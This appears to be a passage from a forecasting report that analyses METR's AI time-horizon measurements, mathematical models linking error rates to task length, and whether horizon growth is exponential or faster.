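A reader of Greenblatt's post proposed measuring how easily a project can be divided by asking how long each person in a relay would need to work on it. To recreate an existing program, for example, a newcomer can pick one failed test, see how the original behaves and fix the copy. A relay of people who each stayed for a few days might finish a project that would take one person months. The reader thought that the horizon behind some of the most impressive AI projects could be as short as a few days by this measure. Greenblatt broadly agreed, and suggested limiting the relay to about 100 times the usual labour. He added that an AI with a one-week horizon on this measure could speed up AI research a lot, whereas a one-week horizon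 in METR's sense would matter much less.

Researchers could run the relay with people instead of AI. If programmers who each left after a week could finish a year-long project at a reasonable cost, the project would be suitable for chaining. If they failed, an AI that could do only a week of work would probably fail too, unless it was much better than people at working from notes. For AI systems, the most direct test is to give agent teams longer and longer projects without lengthening each agent's part. If chaining works, the success rate should hardly fall. The large projects that agent teams have already completed are weaker evidence, because most had results that were easy to check.

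### Weeks of real work and weeks on a test

All three claims are about real work, but METR's day-long tasks look more like work trials than a day in an actual job, and any week-long tasks it adds probably will too. So by the time an AI can do weeks of real work, its measured time horizon may be several months. If growth is still exponential when models reach one week on the tests, that will be only weak evidence against the argument.

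The size of the gap affects when the argument could first apply. Greenblatt estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tests. In the discussion of his earlier essay *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, Newman favoured a substantial discount because METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code, though he was unsure how to apply it to future models. The dates below assume that "weeks of real work" means 80 hours, and that the horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months.

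| Test time divided by real time | Test horizon needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 hours | May 2027 |
| 3 | 240 hours | late 2027 |
| 5 | 400 hours | early 2028 |
| 18 | 1,440 hours | August 2028 |

Even the largest gap leaves more than three years before the end of 2031, so the qualification makes the projected date later but doesn't refute the argument. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, the date in the last row would be spring 2030.

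A horizon of years is harder to interpret in terms of real work. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long work involves other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole project without feedback. METR has no tasks that would show which of these its measure implies.

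People seldom write software for months without feedback. If a manager reviews the work every week, an employee never goes more than a week without correction, and the manager does some of the planning needed to link the weeks of work together. An AI that can do weeks of real work might therefore need few changes to take part in a project lasting years. To run the project alone, it would also have to do the manager's job.

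## Mathematical models linking error rates to task length

Whether an AI can chain week-long pieces into a year of work depends on how often it fails at a piece and how often it fixes the failure. Several researchers have modelled this with formulas that convert an AI's error rate into a time horizon. Researchers can use these formulas to calculate how quickly error rates would have to fall for time horizons to grow faster than exponentially.

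### A constant failure rate

The simplest formula assumes that an AI is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting the minutes in human working time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. If λ is the failure rate, the chance of completing a task of length t is

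S(t) = exp(−λt)

If an AI fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of length 0.693/λ hours, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported corresponds to a failure rate of about 2.6% per hour, and a 2,000-hour horizon to about 0.035%. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an AI with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

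The horizon doubles whenever the failure rate λ halves, so if λ halves at a steady pace, the horizon grows exponentially. For growth to be faster than exponential, each halving would have to take less time than the last. This would happen if λ fell by the same amount every month. For example, if λ started at 2.6% and fell by a quarter of a percentage point per month, it would reach zero in under eleven months, and the horizon would be infinite. But reliability seldom improves that way, because developers tend to fix the most common errors first and the remaining ones are harder to find.

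The formula also predicts that an AI's 80% horizon is 0.322 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Newer models fit less well. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes and its 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, a ratio of 0.07. A constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of about 4 hours 40 minutes. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting the following month, but the ratio would have to more than quadruple to match the prediction.

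Part of the gap may come from METR's choice of curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fit is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. This tends to make the curve too shallow, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Moss argued in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that published 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. The ratio between the two horizons is therefore weak evidence against a constant failure rate.

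### Accuracy per step

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, counted steps instead of hours. If an AI gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of this many steps:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the feasible task length from 69 steps to 693, though the improvement would look trivial on a test of single steps. Exponential growth in task length therefore needs only shrinking gains in accuracy, from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75% and so on. If accuracy instead rose by a tenth of a percentage point with every new model, growth would be faster than exponential. The first three models after 99% would manage 77, 86 and 99 steps, and the last three before 100% would manage 231, 346 and 693.

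The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If accuracy were constant, that failure rate would mean getting only about 95% of turns right, so the models' accuracy must have fallen after the first turn.

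To find out why, the researchers altered the model's record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they put into it, the more mistakes the model made on turn 100. With an error-free record, the largest models were still nearly perfect on that turn, so the length of the record was not their main problem. But they did get worse when the record contained mistakes, and increasing model size did not prevent this. This is probably because language models are trained to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more of them.

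Reasoning removed this effect. Qwen3 models that worked through the problem before answering did just as well on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Telling non-reasoning models to check their own answers helped only partly. The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than about six. GPT-5 managed 2,176, which would mean one error in roughly 10,000 steps if accuracy were constant. Because additions can be done in any order, this result is weaker evidence about work in which each step depends on the last.

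When a model stops copying its own mistakes, its time horizon jumps, but this gain happens only once. For the horizon to keep growing faster than exponentially, developers would have to find and remove other sources of error at ever shorter intervals.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) later tested nine models on several kinds of task. It reports that in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell by a constant proportion with each added step, as the formula predicts. In most of the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain task length and then failed abruptly. The kind of task mattered nearly as much as the model. Success fell fastest on a cipher-editing task, where one wrong edit spoils everything after it.

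### Whether failure becomes less likely during a task

Ord's formula has a natural extension that lets the failure rate change as the work proceeds:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the overall scale and k the shape. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, an AI becomes less likely to fail in the next hour the further it gets into a task, and when k is above 1 it becomes more likely to. Hamilton (2026) fitted this formula to METR's data and found that k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people it was about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his constant failure rate was probably wrong.

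With this formula, halving the failure rate at every point in a task multiplies the time horizon by 2 to the power of 1/k. That is a factor of 2 when k is 1, about 3.2 when k is 0.6 and about 1.4 when k is 2. If k stays the same from one model to the next and the failure rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially, whatever the value of k. The horizon grows faster than exponentially only if k keeps falling, so that each halving multiplies the horizon by a larger factor than the last, or if the halvings come more and more quickly. Hamilton found no link between a model's size and its k, and Ord noted that k had changed little over the years as models improved through lower failure rates.

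A fixed k would also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same pace, even though one might expect high reliability to come more slowly. If k is fixed, the curve keeps its shape, so a lower failure rate lengthens every horizon by the same factor. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) lists this matching growth as a puzzle in METR's results.

However, the measured failure rate may be falling only because the results pool easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 10% per hour and the other half a constant rate of 1%. The pooled failure rate would drop from 5.5% per hour at the start to about 1.1% after 50 hours, because almost all the runs that had not yet failed would be on the easier tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that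 it cannot be ruled out from METR's curves. Whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

Repeated attempts at the same task contain more information. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence of a falling failure rate. The results for the five leading models in METR's original data suggested a rising failure rate. The newer data were less clear, and the finding disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with real people. The analysis also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

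Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. The same 24 steps were either the whole task or the first half of a 48-step task. Qwen3-8B got all 24 right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short task, but only 573 of 800 at the long one. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop on chains of 48 and 96 steps. The assumption can clearly fail, but the size of the effect may not carry over to software projects, since these were small models doing sums.

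If longer tasks make even their early steps harder, halving the basic error rate less than doubles the time horizon. Splitting a task could avoid this effect. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. This is encouraging for chaining AI workers together, but it worked because the model started from a value known to be right. Workers in a chain would have to check their own intermediate results.

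### Catching and repairing errors

If an AI makes λ mistakes per hour and repairs a share r of them, its effective failure rate is λ(1 − r), and its time horizon is

H = 0.693 / (λ(1 − r))

As r approaches 1, the horizon rises without limit, even if the AI makes as many mistakes as ever.

An AI that makes a mistake about every four hours and repairs 90% of its mistakes has a 27-hour horizon. The table compares two hypothetical paths of improvement from there. At each step, the share of mistakes it repairs rises by two percentage points on the first path, while the share it leaves unrepaired halves on the second.

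| Step | Repaired, equal gains | Time horizon | Repaired, misses halve | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 27 hours | 90% | 27 hours |
| 1 | 92% | 34 hours | 95% | 54 hours |
| 2 | 94% | 45 hours | 97.5% | 108 hours |
| 3 | 96% | 68 hours | 98.75% | 216 hours |
| 4 | 98% | 135 hours | 99.4% | 432 hours |
| 5 | 100% | infinite | 99.7% | 864 hours |

The first path is faster than exponential and the second is exponential, although the second is ahead until the last step. If the rate of mistakes and the share of them missed each halve every year, the horizon quadruples every year, which is still exponential growth. Better error recovery makes growth faster than exponential only if the share of missed errors falls by a larger proportion in each period than in the one before.

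There may also be an upper limit on r. If 1% of mistakes can't be noticed until it is too late, such as a wrong decision about what to build, r can't exceed 99%. The time horizon of the AI in the example then couldn't rise above 270 hours until the AI made fewer mistakes in the first place. Growth could be faster than exponential as r approached this limit and slower afterwards.

Repairs take work too, and an AI can make new mistakes while doing them. If it makes a mistake every 3.9 hours, repairs that take two hours each roughly double the total work. If repairs take four hours, new mistakes appear faster than the AI can fix the old ones, and the project never ends. Modestly faster repairs could therefore take an AI from being unable to finish long projects to finishing them with a reasonable amount of work. This is one way time horizons could jump with little warning, provided the AI notices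 nearly all of its mistakes.

The evidence on how well AI models recover from mistakes is indirect. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success rate would have been about 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. Hamilton takes the lower k for people as a sign that they correct errors better than AI does. Ord pointed out that a mixture of stronger and weaker people, or of easier and harder tasks, would produce the same pattern. A direct test would be to plant mistakes in half-finished projects, count how many an AI finds and repairs, and repeat this with each new model.

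### The hardest part of a task

Long tasks contain more steps, but they are also more likely to contain a very hard one. Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, built a model on this second fact alone. Imagine that the difficulty of each part of a task is a random number. A task draws n_T of these numbers and the AI draws n_M from the same source, and the AI succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. The highest of all the numbers is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance of success is

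n_M / (n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to task length, this model is METR's curve with its steepness β fixed at 1. Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, found that the fitted steepness ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 for 14 AI models and was 0.56 for people. Errors in the human times would flatten the curve, which might explain why most values were somewhat below 1. The February 2026 horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 imply a steepness of about 0.5, much further from 1.

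Hilton's hardest-part model predicts much more success on very long tasks than Ord's original constant-rate model. Under Hilton's model, an AI with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 9% of 270-hour tasks, compared with 0.1% under Ord's. Hilton acknowledged that the constant-rate model leaves out recovery from small errors and that the hardest-part model leaves out failures on the easier parts. In reply, Ord suggested a model in which the AI has to pass every part in a sequence of varying difficulty. Hilton thought such a combination more realistic but doubted that the data were good enough to fit it.

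The AI's time horizon in this model is proportional to n_M, so it grows exponentially if n_M doubles at a steady pace. Hilton cites research on the board game Hex in which an AI with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the games. The formula gives the same result if n_M is proportional to computing power. On that assumption, doubling the time horizon would require doubling computing power, however long the tasks had become, so growth would not inherently accelerate.

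That changes if difficulty grows more slowly than length. Suppose every doubling of task length adds the same number of draws, perhaps because long projects mostly repeat the kinds of work found in shorter ones. If an AI's n_M grew exponentially, each doubling of its horizon would then take less time than the last. If no project longer than a year contained anything harder than the hardest part of a one-year project, n_T would stop rising at one year, and an AI good enough for one-year projects would be good enough for projects of any length. This is Lifland's claim about skills in mathematical form. It depends on long projects being like this, and the fits to METR's tasks cannot show whether they are, because those tasks last only hours.

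### Missing abilities and the data that supply them

The formulas so far leave open why the error rate falls, but *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* (Sourbut, 2026) proposes a reason. It treats a task as a collection of smaller requirements, with more requirements in longer tasks. The AI can meet some kinds of requirement and not others. If it still can't meet a fraction P of all the kinds, its chance of completing a task with n requirements is (1 − P)ⁿ. This is the step-accuracy formula again, except that the AI fails mainly because it lacks an ability and seldom because of a random slip.

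Results from repeated attempts support this reading. If an AI fails a task because it lacks an ability, it should fail that task every time. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a model's attempts at one of METR's tasks had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. So trying again would often not help, and an AI that checked its work carefully could still get stuck.

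Sourbut's best guess is that P falls as developers train models on more examples of relevant work. The data have grown roughly exponentially, so if P falls by a constant factor with each doubling, the time horizon also grows exponentially. For the horizon to grow faster than that, either the data would have to grow faster than exponentially or each doubling would have to remove a larger share of the remaining gaps than the last. The second would be an inherent effect and would require models to generalise better and better from what they had already learned.

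Sourbut expected growth to slow instead. Developers can create practice tasks in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but the practice takes computing power. He estimated that developers were increasing this computing power perhaps tenfold a year, and that the increase might soon drop to about fourfold a year and eventually to one and a half times. If tenfold growth goes with today's doubling time of 3.6 months, fourfold growth would give a doubling time of six months, and growth of one and a half times about 20 months. He wrote this in May 2026, and the slowdown had not appeared in METR's measurements by November.

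*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has a similar model, in which the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of computing power. Under OpenAI's projections of its computing power, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than simply extending the trend suggests. In both models, each doubling of the time horizon takes the same proportional increase in data or computing power, so the doubling factor d measured against that input is 1. Neither model derives this from how training works. Sourbut describes the relation between data and errors as a regularity that isn't fully explained, so the relation could change once models can do weeks of work.

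## The measured trend from 2019 to late 2026

If each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, METR's measurements should eventually show it. METR's March 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019. It also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, with a doubling every three to five months. That faster estimate was based on only six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026. Later measurements confirmed that growth had become faster, but it is much less clear whether it is still getting faster.

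The table lists some of the leading models and how long a doubling took between each one and the one before it.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 6.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 6.5 |
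| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 1.8 |
| Best public model, on new tasks | by November 2026 | 27 hours | at most 8 |

The last column varies a lot because the individual estimates are so uncertain, so a doubling time fitted to many models is better evidence than the gap between any two. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had only 19 software tasks that it expected to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% is near or beyond the longest in the data, and METR has to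 extrapolate to estimate it. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### From seven months to about four

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. This could reflect steady acceleration, but Greenblatt noted that the data also fitted a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth at close to the old rate. He had seen reasonably strong arguments for much faster progress, which might have brought an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 fell far short of that.

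Time horizons grew faster over the rest of 2025. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the year's doubling time at roughly 3.5 months (107 days).

In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its test, removed some flawed ones and changed the software that runs them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. It had been 165 days on the original tasks, as *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* notes, and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The doubling time fell by about a fifth even though the two fits used mostly the same models, so the new tasks and software probably account for most of the drop.

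Forecasters lowered their estimates of the doubling time in response to both the new tasks and the new models. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had previously put the present doubling time at 5.5 months. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland his to 4.5, partly because the newest models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. They did not report that the trend had steepened.

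### Whether the doubling time shrank during 2026

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* had estimated the same rate at the start of the year by combining two fits, which gave doubling times of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and about three months for models from 2025 alone.

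Comparing doubling times is misleading unless the fits cover the same period. The table lists the main doubling times. The two from April 2026 come from METR's results file, which *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* summarises.

| Fit | Models covered | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 |
| Poleg, April 2026 | 2019 to April 2026 | 6.2 |
| *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, original tasks | since 2023 | 5.4 |
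| METR, January 2026, revised tasks | since 2023 | 4.3 |
| Poleg, April 2026 | 2023 to April 2026 | 4.2 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 6.1 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | January to August 2025 | 4.4 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 2024 and 2025 | 4 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 2025 | 3 |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | current pace, on new tasks | 3.6 |

The two fits that start in 2023 and use the revised tasks give the cleanest comparison for early 2026. Between January and April, METR added several strong models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The doubling time fell from 131 days to 129, so these models barely steepened the existing trend. METR also corrected a fitting mistake in March. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to about 12 and may have hidden a small acceleration.

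There is no comparison as good for the rest of the year. November's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is 15% shorter than April's. But METR changed the tasks again in November, and the estimate changed by more than that in January, when the tasks changed but the models mostly did not. A doubling time of 3.6 months would also be a slowdown from the three months for 2025 alone. If the November fit includes models from 2024 or 2025, it partly describes the same progress as the earlier fits. The doubling time may have shrunk during 2026, but these figures don't show that it did.

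Cotra's forecasts show how much the choice of tasks matters. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March, she thought this was much too low because of Opus 4.6, and she guessed over 100 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours, close to her first forecast. But her March guess was for tasks like those METR was using then, and the November figure came from harder ones, so it does not show that she was wrong to raise her forecast. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

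November's doubling time of 3.6 months does count against an expected slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months by the end of 2026 or in 2027. It argued that companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Once this took up a large share of their computing power, they would no longer be able to expand it so quickly.

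### Three curves through the same points

Researchers have fitted three kinds of curve to these measurements: a single exponential since 2019, two exponentials with a break around 2024, and a smooth curve that grows faster than exponentially.

In its March 2025 paper, METR compared the exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted much better than either. This is evidence against acceleration as fast as a standard hyperbola's, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before (a doubling factor d of 0.5). It does not rule out the slower acceleration that forecasters of superexponential growth usually suggest, with d closer to 0.9.

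Time horizons have since grown faster than a seven-month doubling time would predict. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, that rate would have given about three hours a year later, which is below Opus 4.6's confidence interval. A single exponential with a doubling time of a little over six months can still fit the whole series, but it misses the recent speed-up.

A single exponential fits better on a different benchmark. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses unusual machine-learning problems, with human times estimated by language models. It found that time horizons doubled about every five months, and one exponential fitted the data well from June 2023 to February 2026. However, the models cannot use outside tools in this test, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests that companies have trained them less for working without tools. A change in the growth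 rate would also be hard to detect, because only about a year of the data comes from before reasoning models.

The case for a break rests partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. The ECI also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. If the faster growth in time horizons came only from METR's choice of tasks, a broader index would probably not have sped up at the same time. But the two measures are not fully independent, because AI companies put much of their effort into the programming and mathematics that benchmarks tend to cover.

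A smoothly accelerating curve can fit the recent data about as well. In the next table, all three curves start at 59 minutes in February 2025. The first doubles every seven months and the second every four months. The third takes five months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Date | Measured horizon | Every 7 months | Every 4 months | 5 months at first, then shrinking |
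|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 3.6 hours |
| February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.4 hours |
| November 2026 | 27 hours, on new tasks | 7.8 hours | 37 hours | 35 hours |
| End of 2027 | – | 29 hours | 370 hours | 1,900 hours |

The last two curves are almost equal in November 2026, and both fall inside the confidence intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. By the end of 2027 they would differ by a factor of five, and the accelerating one would become infinite in spring 2029. So a good fit to the data since 2025 is very weak evidence of which curve will hold.

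Traced backwards, the accelerating curve reaches GPT-4's four-minute horizon 25 months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the real gap of 23 months. On METR's seven-month trend, horizons doubled about seven times in the 49 months between early 2019 and GPT-4, but on the accelerating curve those doublings would have taken about 82 months. A doubling factor of 0.9 therefore fits the period since 2023 but not the whole series, unless growth was exponential at first and became faster than exponential later. A factor closer to 1 could fit the whole series better, but it would also put the infinite horizon much later.

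Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AIs than 2-minute tasks, which can make growth look too fast while models' horizons are in that range. The leading models were in it between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before the fastest growth. During 2025 their horizons rose from about one hour to about five, where difficulty increases with task length at close to the normal rate. Growth in 2023 and 2024 would therefore have looked too fast, and the real speed-up in 2025 may have been larger than it appears.

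Horizons at 80% reliability give less support to acceleration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes, GPT-5's was 25 minutes (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), and Opus 4.6's was 1 hour 3 minutes when METR first published it. Over the year to February 2026, the 80% horizon doubled about every 5.5 months, compared with 3.2 months for the 50% horizon. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* saw the 80% figures hardly grow after GPT-4, rise steeply up to o3, and then return to the earlier slope. That pattern would fit Greenblatt's single jump better than a smooth curve. But METR's method tends to understate 80% horizons and overstate 50% ones, so some of the difference between the two trends may come from the fitting.

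### How much weight an accelerating fit deserves

Hilton, who proposed the hardest-part model of task difficulty, has argued that it is unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. He is sceptical of superexponential growth without AI speeding up AI research, which is the case this report considers.

His view has good statistical grounds. An exponential needs only a starting point and a slope, while an accelerating curve also needs a rate at which the slope changes. Estimating that rate requires comparing the slopes in two periods, each based on a handful of noisy measurements, so small errors have large effects. For example, Greenblatt's estimates for 2024 and 2025, if exact, imply that the doubling time fell by more than a quarter in a year. But if a single jump with o3 caused that fall, we could infer nothing from it about the next year.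 A forecaster can allow for faster growth by using an exponential with an uncertain slope, without assuming that the slope will keep increasing.

A forecaster from the AI Futures Project replied that they mostly agreed about the data. They gave past measurements slightly more weight as evidence of acceleration, but did not think these did much to distinguish exponential from superexponential growth. The group had included a superexponential option mainly for conceptual reasons, and the forecaster disagreed most with Hilton about the argument that very long tasks require few new skills. One of the group's models had also allowed growth to switch from exponential to superexponential at a certain point. The forecaster called this fairly ad hoc, but a doubling factor of 0.9 would need a curve of this kind to fit the data from 2019.

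Hilton's limit applies to what the measurements can show, so someone could accept it and still think superexponential growth quite likely on conceptual grounds. On such grounds, the AI Futures Project gave exponential and superexponential growth equal weight in its original forecast. The 2026 data did little to reduce the disagreement. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people still strongly disagreed about how superexponential the trend should be when plotted against effective compute. They gave this as one reason to look for forecasting methods that do not depend on time horizons.

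### *AI 2027*'s curve against the results

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a graph in which the 80% time horizon grew superexponentially and reached four hours at the end of 2025. In August, GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. A commenter on tdo's page took this as strong evidence against the curve, since no model seemed likely to do eight times better by the end of the year. The commenter was right about the graph, as even Opus 4.6, in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of about one hour.

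However, the graph contained an error and did not show what the forecasting model predicted, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) explained in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the 80% horizon had advanced at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, and at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, chosen to match the speed of the scenario.

The second result is a success for the model, but it is weak evidence on whether growth is superexponential. The 80% horizon doubled only about twice between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. With a doubling factor of 0.9, the doubling time would have shrunk by about a fifth over those two doublings, too little to detect in such noisy measurements. An exponential with the right starting speed would have matched the results about as well. The model was right mainly in predicting faster growth than the seven-month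 trend.

The 2026 results again fall short of the original scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario's curve with 80% horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google and found the curve 111 and 114 times too high. Most of that gap comes from comparing test tasks with everyday work, which is messier. Naam also estimated the same models' horizons on METR's tests from their ECI scores, and got 33 and 41 times the companies' internal figures. So on METR's scale, the curve was about three times too high, which is a delay of roughly six months at 3.6 months per doubling.

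That estimate is less direct than the check on 2025 because it depends on converting ECI scores into time horizons. It agrees with the broader comparison by Lifland and colleagues, who judged in August 2026 that events across many measures were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. By November, they thought that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the scenario, but they were judging the pace of research, not the shape of the time-horizon curve.

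## How far measured time horizons can be trusted on long tasks

As of early 2026, METR's data could not have shown faster-than-exponential growth even if it was already happening. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four curves to the results from METR's January task set: an exponential, an accelerating curve, a power law that could bend either way, and a curve that levelled off. All four fitted about equally well. The power law bent upwards, and the levelling curve almost never reached a horizon of one month. The table gives the average dates when the other three reached it, with 95% ranges.

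| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from what Moss had assumed beforehand, so the data contained almost no information about the date. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's 2025 paper, replied that the results go back to 2019. He guessed that an exponential and a power law slightly faster than exponential would fit the whole period best. That would be evidence against strong acceleration since 2019, but not against mild acceleration.

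These ranges are too narrow, as Moss acknowledged, because the analysis treats the human time for each task as exact. These times are least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for telling the curves apart.

### Few long tasks, mostly untimed

Kwa wrote in METR's January 2026 note that the measure was limited because METR had too few tasks longer than two hours and nobody had timed people on most of the longer ones. A week later, METR released a revised set that increased the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But the number of those with a measured human time fell from six to five, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

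With so few long tasks, a single one can change the result a lot. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing one task might have moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20 (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). In an analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry found that the corrected figure of 12 hours dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes without METR's public tasks. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and Barry suspected that the drop showed how much a few tasks can matter.

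High reliability is even harder to measure. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. An AI that completes a long project as a chain of shorter pieces would need reliability of around 99% on each piece, but METR's tests cannot show whether models are close to that.

The choice of tasks can also change the apparent rate of growth. The January revision lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2024, the estimated doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. Both figures cover the same period, so this drop of almost a fifth came from the revision and is not evidence that growth sped up.

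### Errors in the estimated lengths

Barry checked the estimates against tasks that people had also completed, and about 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. Some were plainly wrong. For example, a contributor to HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, wrote in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.
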